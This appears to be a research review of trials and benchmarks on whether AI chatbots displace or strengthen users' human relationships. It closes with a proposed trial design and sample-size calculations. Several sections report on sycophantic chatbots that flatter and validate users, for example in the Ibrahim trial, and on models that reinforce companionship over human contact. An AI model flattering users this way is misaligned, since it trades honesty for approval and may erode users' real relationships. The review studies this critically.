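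Over the three weeks, people given the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a statistically significant difference of 0.20 SD. Time spent with others differed by only −0.03 SD, which was far from significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the effect was on perception, not behaviour.

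The figures don't separate the two outcomes as clearly as the conclusion suggests, though it may well be right. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.18 to 0.12 SD for social time and −0.35 to −0.05 SD for satisfaction, so social time could also have fallen slightly. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, although the researchers had preregistered it.

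The researchers' explanation is that flattery raises what people expect from each other. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. But people in the sycophantic group didn't feel significantly less understood by other people (−0.08 SD), so the gap narrowed mostly because they felt more understood by the chatbot.

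The "more effortful" in the paper's title comes from a separate experiment in which 592 people discussed a problem once with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally turn to. People who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) than those who had used the neutral one, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

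The second result is more worrying for offline ties. If a user feels she has finished talking about a row with her boss, she has one less reason to ring her sister that evening. But this result only covers how users felt just after a chat, and the researchers didn't check whether they had the conversation anyway. The longer trial's measure of social time might have picked up a large drop in calls over the three weeks, though people could also have rung just as often and talked about something else.

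Three weeks may be too short for lower satisfaction to affect how much time people spend together. Much of a person's social time comes from a job, a household or a standing arrangement. Someone who enjoys her Friday dinners slightly less will probably still go to the next one, but it's unclear whether she will still be going a year later.

It is also unclear whether the dinners themselves got worse. She might have judged the same conversations more harshly, or she might have become worse company. Her friends' ratings could help tell these explanations apart.

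The trial probably shows sycophancy at close to its most harmful. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so uncritical support could do more damage than in a chat about holidays. But when 500 people tried all three versions in another experiment, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

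Here are the five trials side by side:

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Result most relevant to ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Word games | No significant difference in social health, loneliness or rated impact on relationships |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, 2 weeks | A human peer; a journal | Only texting a peer reduced loneliness; peers were likeliest to keep up the routine |
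| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference in loneliness or socializing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults, 3 weeks | Mainly a neutral AI | Satisfaction 5.51 with flattery, 5.70 without; social time −0.03 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Colder versions; 1,506 people with one chat | No discernible benefit to psychosocial health |

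The results don't contradict each other, because each trial answers a different question. To see how much this matters, suppose that people with a certain chatbot have ten conversations a week with other people. The apparent effect of the chatbot then depends entirely on what the comparison group does. These figures are invented:

| Comparison group | Conversations a week | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
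|---|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | 10 | None |
| Plays word games and shares the scores | 11 | One fewer |
| Gets a human texting partner | 14 | Four fewer |
| Uses a more flattering chatbot | 9 | One more |

All four answers are correct. But a company that wanted good news could use the last comparison to claim that its chatbot increases human contact by 11%, even though its users would have talked to people just as often without it.

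Ibrahim and colleagues say that sycophantic AI reduces satisfaction. People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied than those who used the neutral one, but the group without AI didn't take the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction. Sycophancy may therefore have lowered satisfaction, or talking a problem through with the neutral version may have raised it. Which explanation is right matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all.

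Language models tend to flatter people by default, so the researchers added a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral version's replies. An ordinary chatbot would probably have fallen between the two versions, so switching from an ordinary chatbot to a neutral one might improve satisfaction by less than 0.20 SD.

A group without AI makes the comparison easier to interpret, but the groups may differ in more than AI use. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the group without AI filled in two surveys and did nothing in between, while the others spent 12 sessions writing about their problems, so any difference between them could come from the writing. The groups also had different chances to drop out. In the AI groups, 15.7% of people failed to complete all their sessions, while 10% of the group without AI failed to complete both surveys. The paper reports no significant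 difference in dropout between conditions, but the statistics it gives (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fit a test comparing only the three AI groups.

Another option is to let the comparison group carry on as usual. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to have emotional or social conversations with a chatbot every day and told 60 others to use AI and the internet as they normally would. The encouraged group said they liked spending time with other people, and this preference grew over the five weeks. But a stronger preference for company doesn't show that they spent more time with others.

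For someone deciding whether to start using a chatbot, the right comparison is a group that carries on as usual, because that is what she would otherwise do. But the comparison gets harder to interpret as more people in that group use chatbots on their own. In the survey Kirk and colleagues gave their participants before the trial, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only about 12% did so weekly or daily. If 12% of a comparison group got the full effect of a chatbot from their own use, a true effect of 0.20 SD would be measured as about 0.18 SD. At 50%, it would be measured as 0.10 SD, and a trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

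## What happens to people's social lives when they stop using AI?

As more people use chatbots, it becomes harder to find a comparison group that doesn't. One way around this is a deactivation experiment, in which researchers recruit people who already use a technology and randomly assign some of them to stop for a while. If those who stop then see more of their friends than those who continue, the technology was probably displacing some of that contact.

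This design also lets researchers study people who have built habits around a chatbot, such as someone who has asked ChatGPT things every day for two years, rather than the beginners in trials that hand out a chatbot such as Replika for three weeks. Dora Zhao, the Stanford doctoral student who led the main AI deactivation trial, said that there were already many "adoption experiments" and that her team wanted to study sustained use (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

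Stopping AI use doesn't exactly reverse the effects of starting, though. A user who has let her friendships lapse can't restore them in two weeks. If she knows she will soon get ChatGPT back, she may also save her questions for it instead of asking a friend. Both would make AI's effect on her social life look smaller than it is. But losing a familiar tool overnight might also lead her to ask people for more help than she would if she had never relied on AI.

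### The Facebook precedent

The best-known model for this kind of study is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants spent less time online and more time on offline activities, including socializing with family and friends and watching TV alone. Their wellbeing improved, and they kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended.

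Later evidence suggests that less of the freed time goes offline than people's own reports might imply. Before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). They paid about a quarter of them to deactivate for six weeks and the rest for one week. App records showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The researchers say the self-reports in the 2020 study had not made this clear.

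The evidence on loneliness is also fairly weak. *Digital bridges to social connection* combined five trials in which young people cut down on social media. Loneliness fell by 0.24 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.50 to a rise of 0.02. The two trials that measured social connectedness found no effect on it.

Paying the control group to stop using social media for one week makes the two groups more alike, but it also means everyone knows they are in a study about giving up social media. The groups therefore have more similar reasons to drop out or slant their answers.

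### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues adopted this design for a trial they ran between May and July 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day.

Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The extension wouldn't have detected someone using Gemini on their phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report such use. Of those who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

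All participants received five main surveys: one before the break, two during it that covered only the primary outcomes, and fuller ones halfway through and at the end. They also received 11 daily surveys and a follow-up survey two weeks after the break.

These are the differences between the groups, after allowing for where each group started. The intervals are approximate and come from the published p-values.

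| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 SD | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| People interacted with each day | +0.15 SD | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | 0.00 to 0.28 |
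| Time spent socializing each day | +0.13 SD | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 SD | −0.20 to 0.11 |

These effects are small. A fall of 0.10 SD would leave the average person in the two-week group less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. If the number of conversations people have in a week has an SD of 5, 0.18 SD is just under one extra conversation a week.

According to the abstract, the break significantly increased the time people spent socializing, but the average increase over the two weeks wasn't significant (p = 0.077). The gap between the groups did widen significantly, by 0.024 SD a day. At that rate, it would have grown from about zero at the start to nearly 0.3 SD by the end. Perhaps people needed a few days to change their habits. A longer break would show whether the gap keeps growing.

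The social gains didn't seem to come at the expense of work. There was also no sign that people without AI worked longer and saw less of their friends, as they might have, since AI is supposed to save time. Emotional state didn't change significantly, but this is weak evidence of no effect, because the Facebook effect on emotional state was only 0.06 SD and took nearly 20,000 people to detect.

The fall in loneliness was larger at follow-up, but the two intervals overlap a lot and only 442 people answered, so this doesn't show that the benefit grew. The cause is also unclear. The break may have revived friendships that continued after it ended, or people may have kept using AI less, although their reports of this don't match their ChatGPT logs well. The follow-up measured wellbeing and AI use but not social contact, so it can't show whether people were still seeing more of each other.

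### Did people turn back to each other?

Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe might text her sister, and the two may end up talking about something else. Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces contact partly by removing the need for small requests like this, even when the user didn't go to it for company.

When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. That is about 20 people if all 263 who finished the trial answered. Seeking more interaction in general came up in 18.8% of responses, and having more free time or fewer distractions in 9.2%. Overall, 41.5% of responses described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse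 or mixed ones.

These accounts help explain how a break might work, but there was no control group to compare the percentages with, and asking about changes may have led people to look for improvements. A separate preprint by Chow, Saha and colleagues points in a similar direction: 248 knowledge workers who read hypothetical scenarios said they would be less likely to ask colleagues for help when AI was involved, according to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*. This finding concerns the workers' intentions rather than their behaviour.

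Zhao and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They looked at people's social lives halfway through the break and their loneliness at the end:

**indirect effect = effect of the break on social life × link between social life and later loneliness**

The estimated effect through time spent socializing was −0.025 SD, about a quarter of the overall fall of 0.10 SD. The estimated effect through satisfaction with social interactions was −0.054 SD, about half of the overall fall. These estimates come from separate models, so adding them would probably count some of the same effect twice.

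Random assignment supports only the first half of that calculation, because it didn't determine who then had a good week with their friends. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and it is best read as a sign that their explanation is plausible.

How much people had used AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell when they stopped. This fits less well with the explanation that AI takes the place of conversations, because the heaviest users should then have gained most. People who had held their accounts for longer did benefit more, by about 0.11 SD for each extra SD of account age. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, but early adopters may also differ from other users in many ways.

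### How far can the results be trusted?

The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the fall in loneliness. A simple comparison of the 500 people who finished would detect a true effect of 0.10 SD only about one time in five. Their main analysis was about twice as precise because it used every survey and adjusted for people's starting scores, but an estimate still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect was 0.05 SD, any significant fall the trial found would have greatly overestimated it.

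Zhao and colleagues had preregistered a different main analysis. They planned to compare scores at the end of the break after adjusting for scores at the start, but instead they used a model that included all the surveys and added demographic characteristics. Researchers who change a model after seeing the data can end up with the version that happens to give a significant result, and the p-value for loneliness, 0.028, is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues reply that a version of the original analysis gave estimates of similar size in the same direction, and that leaving out the demographic characteristics didn't change the results. This is reassuring about the size of the effect, but the estimates from that version may not have been statistically significant.

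Dropout is a more serious problem. In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group could earn a much larger bonus. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were the ones whose social lives were improving, the comparison would make the two-week break look better than it was.

Suppose the people who left the two-week group were no different from those who stayed. Then, by a rough calculation, the true effect on loneliness would be zero only if the missing controls ended up about 0.4 SD less lonely than the controls who stayed. That seems unlikely, but half that difference would halve the effect.

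Zhao and colleagues dealt with dropout in two ways. Their main model used the answers people had given before they left. In the check based on the original plan, they gave more weight to remaining participants who resembled the dropouts, and the estimates were again similar. Neither method would help if people left because of something that their earlier answers didn't reflect, such as a new relationship.

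All the social outcomes are also self-reported. People paid to go two weeks without AI can probably guess what the researchers are interested in, especially when daily surveys ask how many people they have talked to, and this may influence their answers. The controls' one-day break should reduce this demand effect but can't remove it. The best evidence against a large demand effect is that the two-week group didn't report being significantly happier. People trying to please the researchers would probably have reported that too.

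The trial's funding is less of a worry. An OpenAI grant covered participants' compensation, but the company had no role in the design or analysis and no obvious reason to want this result.

A two-week break probably leads people like those in the trial to have slightly more contact with others. The increase in contact is more convincing than the fall in loneliness because it appears in both the main surveys and the daily ones. But both sets of surveys rely on the same participants' own reports, and nobody has repeated the trial with call records or friends' accounts.

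### What does this mean for support chatbots?

Most participants weren't using ChatGPT for support. 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity, and about a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations. The trial is therefore evidence about displacement by general assistants, but can't show what would happen if people gave up a chatbot they confide in.

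The effect could well be larger for support chatbots. A user who loses her usual place to talk about a bad day has more reason to call a friend than one who loses help with spreadsheets. But if she has nobody to call, a break would leave her lonelier without increasing her contact with anyone.

Losing an AI companion against their will may leave people more distressed and lonely. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 cases in which companies shut down or changed AI companions between 2023 and 2026. Immediately afterwards, Reddit posts in the affected communities showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression. Expressions of loneliness increased more after changes that did more to break the relationship.

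These cases differ from a voluntary break with a fixed end date. Do and colleagues included any complete loss of a companion, but they included other changes only if those had already caused a documented backlash, which makes distress more likely to show up. They also measured users' posts rather than their contact with other people in person. Still, a deactivation trial among companion users would need to warn participants beforehand and let them return early.

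Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as her partner would probably refuse, so such a trial might miss the people who matter most and make giving up a companion look easier than it is.

A chatbot designed for bridging could have the opposite effect from the general assistants in this trial. If it reminds a user to call her sister every Sunday, she might call less often without it. But if it helped her revive an old friendship last year, and the two now meet every week without prompting, they will probably keep meeting after she stops using it. A deactivation experiment would then show no effect on her contact with that friend, even though the chatbot had brought them back together.

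## Have chatbots designed to encourage human contact been shown to increase it?

No, but hardly anyone has tested it. A direct test would give everyone the same chatbot, have it encourage a random half to contact people, and measure whether they did. Four searches of arXiv, a site where many AI researchers post their papers, found no such trial. One may still exist, because the searches didn't cover the web or the news and barely covered medical journals.

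Trials that measured people's social lives did not vary whether the chatbot encouraged human contact. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games, and Fang and colleagues varied how people used ChatGPT. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that few studies have looked at AI's effects on relationships.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which is about how relationships with AI companions should end, proposes that the app affirm users' social abilities and then tell them, "Reach out to a friend you haven't talked to in a while!" Designers could test this, but similar encouragement didn't get more people to message old friends in Aknin and Sandstrom's experiment.

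Rehearsing with a chatbot may be more promising because practice did help in those experiments, although participants practiced by messaging real friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of teenagers in which 18% used AI companions to practice social interactions. A trial could test whether people who rehearse a conversation with a chatbot go on to have the real one.

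### One suggestion among many

The closest thing to a randomized test of this is a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot called Sunnie. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 486 American college students to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to go without it. Sunnie recommends some social activities, such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation, as well as things students can do alone, such as journaling and nature walks.

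*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week trial, probably this one, in which participants became less lonely than a group with no intervention and felt more connected to their university. This is encouraging, but students can feel more connected to their university without seeing people there more often.

The trial also can't separate the effect of encouraging human contact from the effects of the app's other features. Even if students with the app had seen more of their friends, the compliments might have been responsible, or the journaling might have improved their mood enough to go out. A company deciding whether its chatbot should encourage people to call their friends would need to know which feature was responsible, though a student deciding whether to install Flourish may not care.

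### Ash users report more close relationships

Ash is a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. They asked participants how many people they could depend on or felt very close to:

| Time since starting | People assessed | Average number of close people |
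|---|---|---|
| Start | 299 | 1.85 |
| 6 weeks | 217 | 2.17 |
| 10 weeks | 159 | 2.19 |
| 6 months | 197 | 2.68 |
| 12 months | 185 | 2.60 |

Gaining three-quarters of a close relationship, on average, is a lot for people who start with fewer than two. But the study had no comparison group, and social networks can grow without any help. In the self-help trial by Seewer and colleagues, which measured networks differently, even people on the waiting list gained an average of about half a person in ten weeks.

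Participants in the Ash study were depressed or anxious when they joined, and many such people recover anyway. About a quarter were also in therapy, and 37% were taking psychiatric medication. As their depression lifts, people may see their friends more often, or they may only feel closer to them.

The timing is also hard to interpret. Most of the gain came between ten weeks and six months, when participants were using Ash much less. From week seven to month six, half of them sent it no more than 1.5 messages a week. Close friendships take months to develop, so a delayed benefit is plausible, but so is recovery unrelated to Ash. Different people also answered at each stage. Hull and colleagues say their findings fit the idea of digital tools as "relational bridges rather than substitutes", but the findings are also consistent with Ash having no effect on anyone's relationships.

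*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger group of 1,284 new Ash users over four weeks. Their satisfaction with their relationships rose from 4.50 to 5.03 on a scale from 1 to 9, an increase of 0.25 SD. The number of days they left home each week rose from 4.83 to 5.10. Leaving home makes it easier to meet people, but this measure also counts outings with no social purpose, such as a dentist appointment. The users joined between January and June, so better weather could explain some of the increase.

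This study had no comparison group either, and it included only people who completed the questionnaire at week four. People who found Ash useless may have left before then. Among those who stayed, the median user's sessions added up to 39 hours in four weeks, although this may include time when the app was open but idle. By Hall's estimate, that is most of the time it takes to make a casual friend, but users might have spent those hours alone even without the app.

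Current or former employees of Slingshot AI, which has an interest in good results, helped write both papers. Independent researchers could repeat the work with a control group and ask how often people see or call their friends.

### A video call to a niece

Some devices place calls instead of only suggesting them. Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, gave Amazon Echo devices, which run the voice assistant Alexa, to 34 people aged 50 to 98 who lived alone in independent-living facilities in the US. For 12 weeks, participants were supposed to spend at least half an hour a day on a set routine that included greetings, jokes, music, meditation and calls to people they already knew.

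Some facilities got an audio-only Echo and others got one with a screen for video calls. Average loneliness across all participants fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 4. The median fall was 0.45 points with the video device and 0.15 with the audio one. Perceived social support also rose more with the video device.

The researchers explain this difference with a theory that people learn better when they see information as well as hear it. A simpler explanation is that people with a screen could see their relatives. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a participant, Richard, who used his Echo to video-call his niece while she was driving a combine harvester. Jones recalls that Richard's face lit up, and that he hadn't seen her for a long time.

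The device may have helped Richard revive a social tie, but the study can't show how often this happened because it measured only loneliness and perceived support as outcomes. The researchers had logs of participants' commands, including phone calls. They report that participants completed an average of 8.5 routine activities a day, with music the most common, but not how many calls participants made or whether those who called more became less lonely.

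The study also had no group without a device. Everyone in a facility got the same type, so the difference between audio and video could reflect another difference between the facilities, such as a busier social calendar. The printed figures are also slightly inconsistent. The average support scores before and after differ by 0.21 points, but the reported average increase is 0.46.

People may have benefited from the Echo itself as well as from the calls. Jones, Hanus and colleagues earlier gave Echo devices to 16 people aged 75 or over for eight weeks (*Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, 2021). *Technological innovations to address social isolation and loneliness in older adults* reports that people who greeted the device in a friendly way had larger falls in loneliness over the first four weeks. But lonelier people also greeted it more, and they had more room to improve.

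### A robot with people behind it

A Japanese trial measured human contact and found no change. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. They randomly assigned 36 to have a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, at home for four weeks. The other 37 went without one until the trial ended.

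Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group than in the control group on the 20-item UCLA scale, or about 0.28 SD (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9 points). The researchers also asked how often people met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives, and converted the answers into contacts per month:

| Group | Contacts per month before | Contacts per month after |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 36.6 | 36.8 |
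| No robot | 37.3 | 37.4 |

The difference in change was 0.1 contacts a month, with a confidence interval from −7.6 to 7.8. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but the robot could still have raised or lowered contact by about 20%. According to the paper's limitations section, the study didn't collect data on how often participants were in contact with others, but the paper reports these figures.

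Participants felt less lonely without seeing or phoning others more, but the robot may not have replaced human contact, because trained human operators wrote its replies. They did so at any hour of the day, and the robot read the replies aloud. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, or about 150 over the four weeks, and the questions about friends, neighbours and relatives didn't cover this contact with the operators.

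Much of the benefit could therefore come from the person behind the device. Students in the trial by Li and colleagues became less lonely after texting a human stranger, but not after texting a chatbot. Murayama and Takase think their results probably apply to automated robots too, because their participants described experiences similar to those reported in studies of such robots. But their participants also said that human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic.

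The robot may also have strengthened some ties in ways the survey missed. Relatives could type messages on their phones for it to read out, and one woman said she was happy to talk to her daughter and grandchildren this way. The survey covered meetings and phone calls (including email and fax), so she might not have counted these messages. Another woman introduced the robot to her friends, which gave them something to talk about.

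In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) examined contact with others only as a baseline characteristic. They combined data from both groups after the control group had also used the robot. Loneliness fell more among people who had less contact with others beforehand, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis for future trials, not as evidence that the robot helps such people more.

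Those combined figures also make the original result seem less reliable. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points when the first group had the robot and by 2.6 on average across both groups, so it must have fallen by only about 1.5 points in the second group. In the paper's statistical model, however, the second group improved more, by about three points. Either adjustment for differences between the groups or a coding error might explain this reversal.

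*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a more positive result from a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone. Those with an AI care robot improved more than a control group on both social isolation and loneliness. However, the explanations from interviews included companionship, a restored routine and greater confidence, which don't necessarily involve other people.

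### What did older technology do for people's networks?

The review by Ibarra and colleagues covers technologies that connected older people directly to others, such as email and video chat. Only about ten of its 25 studies measured the size of people's networks or how much contact they had. These are some of them:

| Technology | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email, internet and a virtual classroom | 300 people, 12 months, randomized | Less loneliness and isolation |
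| Email, internet, Facebook and Skype | 76 people, 4 months, randomized | More social activity; no difference in loneliness |
| Facebook | 41 people, 8 weeks, three groups | No significant difference |
| Skype on a tablet | 52 people, 44 weeks, no control group | Larger networks |
| Video chat and a virtual classroom on a TV | 40 people, 4 to 5 weeks, pilot | Larger networks and less loneliness |
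| Video chat, messages and photos on a tablet | 9 people, 9 weeks, field study | More interactions |

In the trial with 76 people, social activity rose but loneliness didn't change, so a loneliness questionnaire alone would have missed the benefit.

The two reports of larger networks are weaker evidence. Some of these programmes brought participants together online, so the new contacts may have been other people in the study. Six participants in the 44-week Skype study later met in person, which is a good sign.

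We can't learn much about chatbots from these results. Someone who learns to use Skype can call her grandson straight away, whereas a chatbot usually has to persuade her to contact him some other way. The closest thing to a chatbot in the review was a virtual pet on a tablet, which 13 people used for a week. They became less lonely, but a trained helper controlled the pet.

### What can transcripts show?

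Developers can check whether a chatbot encourages human contact more easily than they can check whether users then contact anyone. Hull and colleagues used a language model to sort Ash's replies into ten types of technique, including "support mobilization". In one example of this technique, Ash asked a user who the most supportive people in her network were and suggested that she get in touch with them.

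These suggestions appeared in 7.8% of six-turn conversation segments. Communication coaching, such as suggesting what to say to someone, appeared in 13.4%, and empathy in 97.1%. A typical participant had 55 segments every two weeks, so the chatbot would have encouraged her to contact someone in about four of them.

Three psychologists checked a sample of 55 excerpts. At least two of them agreed with the software in 41 of the 44 cases where it had detected a technique, and in all 11 where it hadn't. That is good agreement, but the sample averaged only about four positive examples for each of the ten techniques.

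The paper doesn't report whether people who received more of these suggestions gained more close relationships. Such a comparison could mislead anyway, because Ash gave more suggestions to people who were more depressed. The suggestions could look useless if those people had fewer friends to contact, or effective if they had more room to recover.

Public benchmarks let anyone compare chatbots in a standard way. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one, *INTIMA*, from 368 prompts based on psychological theories and user data. It classifies a model's replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or being neutral. All the models they tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

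These categories don't line up neatly with human contact. Suppose a user writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands her. These invented replies show the problem:

| Reply | Likely category | Does it point her to anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll always be here for you." | Reinforces companionship | No |
| "I'm an AI, so I can't be your friend." | Maintains a boundary | No |
| "I'm glad you told me. Does your sister know how hard this week has been?" | Could be either | Yes |

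A chatbot that always gave the second reply could score well on boundaries, but its users might end up with nobody to talk to. The user may listen to the third reply because it is warm.

Other benchmarks use longer conversations. Hull and colleagues tested Ash on SIM-VAIL, in which another AI plays a vulnerable user, such as someone with insecure attachment who is becoming dependent on the chatbot. Ash scored 1.39, compared with a median of 4.48 for nine widely used models (lower is better). *CompanionBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for emotional companionship, but a chatbot can be a good companion whether it replaces human contact or encourages it.

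### Do the scores predict contact?

The searches found no study comparing any of these scores with users' later contact with people. INTIMA and SIM-VAIL can't provide that comparison by themselves because they use written prompts or simulated users rather than real ones. Researchers would have to score a chatbot's conversations with real users and then find out whom those users saw or phoned.

The nearest example involves human counsellors. *Evaluation of In-Person Counseling Strategies To Develop Physical Activity Chatbot for Women* (2021) analysed what trainers and female participants said in counselling sessions about exercise, and surveyed the participants about support from friends and family. Participants who talked more about social support gained more support from friends by the end, but there was no such link overall for family support.

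Talking about support may not have caused the gain, since women whose friends were becoming more supportive would have had more to say about them. But friends' support was linked to what the women said, whereas benchmarks like INTIMA score only the chatbot's replies. If a user mentions that she might call her sister on Sunday, her remark may be a better sign of whether she will call than how warmly the chatbot suggested it.

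## What study would show that a given chatbot strengthens ties?

A year-long randomized trial with three groups could show that a chatbot strengthens ties. One group would get the chatbot with its encouragement to contact people, another would get the same chatbot without the encouragement, and the third would get no chatbot. The trial would need at least 750 people, and more realistically about 1,500.

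### Three groups, three comparisons

| Comparison | What it estimates | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging chatbot and no chatbot | The product's whole effect on ties | Someone deciding whether to use it |
| Encouraging chatbot and plain chatbot | The effect of the encouragement | The people designing it |
| Plain chatbot and no chatbot | The effect of having a chatbot to talk to | Anyone worried about displacement |

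Suppose people with no chatbot have ten conversations a week with other people, those with the plain chatbot have eight, and those with the encouraging one have nine. The encouragement adds one conversation a week, but users of the encouraging chatbot still talk to people less than they would have without it. A study that compared only the two chatbots would miss this loss, so showing that a chatbot strengthens ties requires a comparison with no chatbot.

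All three groups should answer the same questions on the same days, which did not happen in the flattery trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The chatbot in that trial also kept no memory between sessions. A trial of a real product should leave its memory on, because a chatbot that remembers a user's sister can ask whether the user has called her.

The best people to recruit are probably those who have just tried to sign up for the chatbot, since they want one. The control group could get free access after a year. Some will use a different chatbot in the meantime, and researchers should record this but keep them in the trial.

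### What to measure, and when

Researchers would survey participants at the start and after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Each survey would include a week of short daily reports on contact and weekly totals of calls and messages, which participants' phones could count without revealing names.

| Outcome | When it matters most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | 1 and 3 months | It can change within days |
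| Network size | 6 and 12 months | By Hall's estimate, a casual friendship takes about six months at two hours a week |
| Quality of existing ties | 6 and 12 months | A few good or bad weeks say little about a relationship |
| Loneliness | Every survey | It helps distinguish bridging from substitution |

With four outcomes, four follow-ups and three comparisons, researchers could run 48 tests. Even if the chatbot had no effect, they should expect two or three to be significant at the 5% level. Before the trial, they should therefore publish a plan that names one main test. I would choose to compare contact frequency at three months between people given the encouraging chatbot and people given no chatbot.

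If that result is significant, researchers can then compare the encouraging and plain chatbots. Testing in a fixed order keeps the risk of any false positive across these two tests at 5%. Treating all three comparisons as equally important would require a stricter threshold and about a third more people.

### How many people?

The number of people needed in each group is:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²**

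Here d is the true effect in SD, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.2 SD, n is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or 392. For 0.1 SD, n is 1,568, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by adjusting for how much contact each person had at the start. The adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's answers at the start and at follow-up. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the sample, to 200 or 800 per group. If 20% of people then drop out, each group has to start with 250 or 1,000.

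Both of those assumptions are optimistic. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. The average was 0.50, and correlations tended to be weaker at longer follow-ups. The averages were higher in the two trials of older people living independently, at 0.66 and 0.67. Loneliness scores a year apart have correlated at 0.73, but the number of people someone sees in a given week is probably less stable than how lonely they generally feel.

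In Zhao and colleagues' study, 20% of participants had dropped out by the end of a two-week break from AI, and 29% by the follow-up two weeks later. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, 63% dropped out.

| Assumptions | People per group for 0.2 SD | People per group for 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment, no dropout | 392 | 1,568 |
| Correlation 0.7, no dropout | 200 | 800 |
| Correlation 0.7, 20% dropout | 250 | 1,000 |
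| Correlation 0.5, 20% dropout | 368 | 1,470 |
| Correlation 0.5, 40% dropout | 490 | 1,960 |

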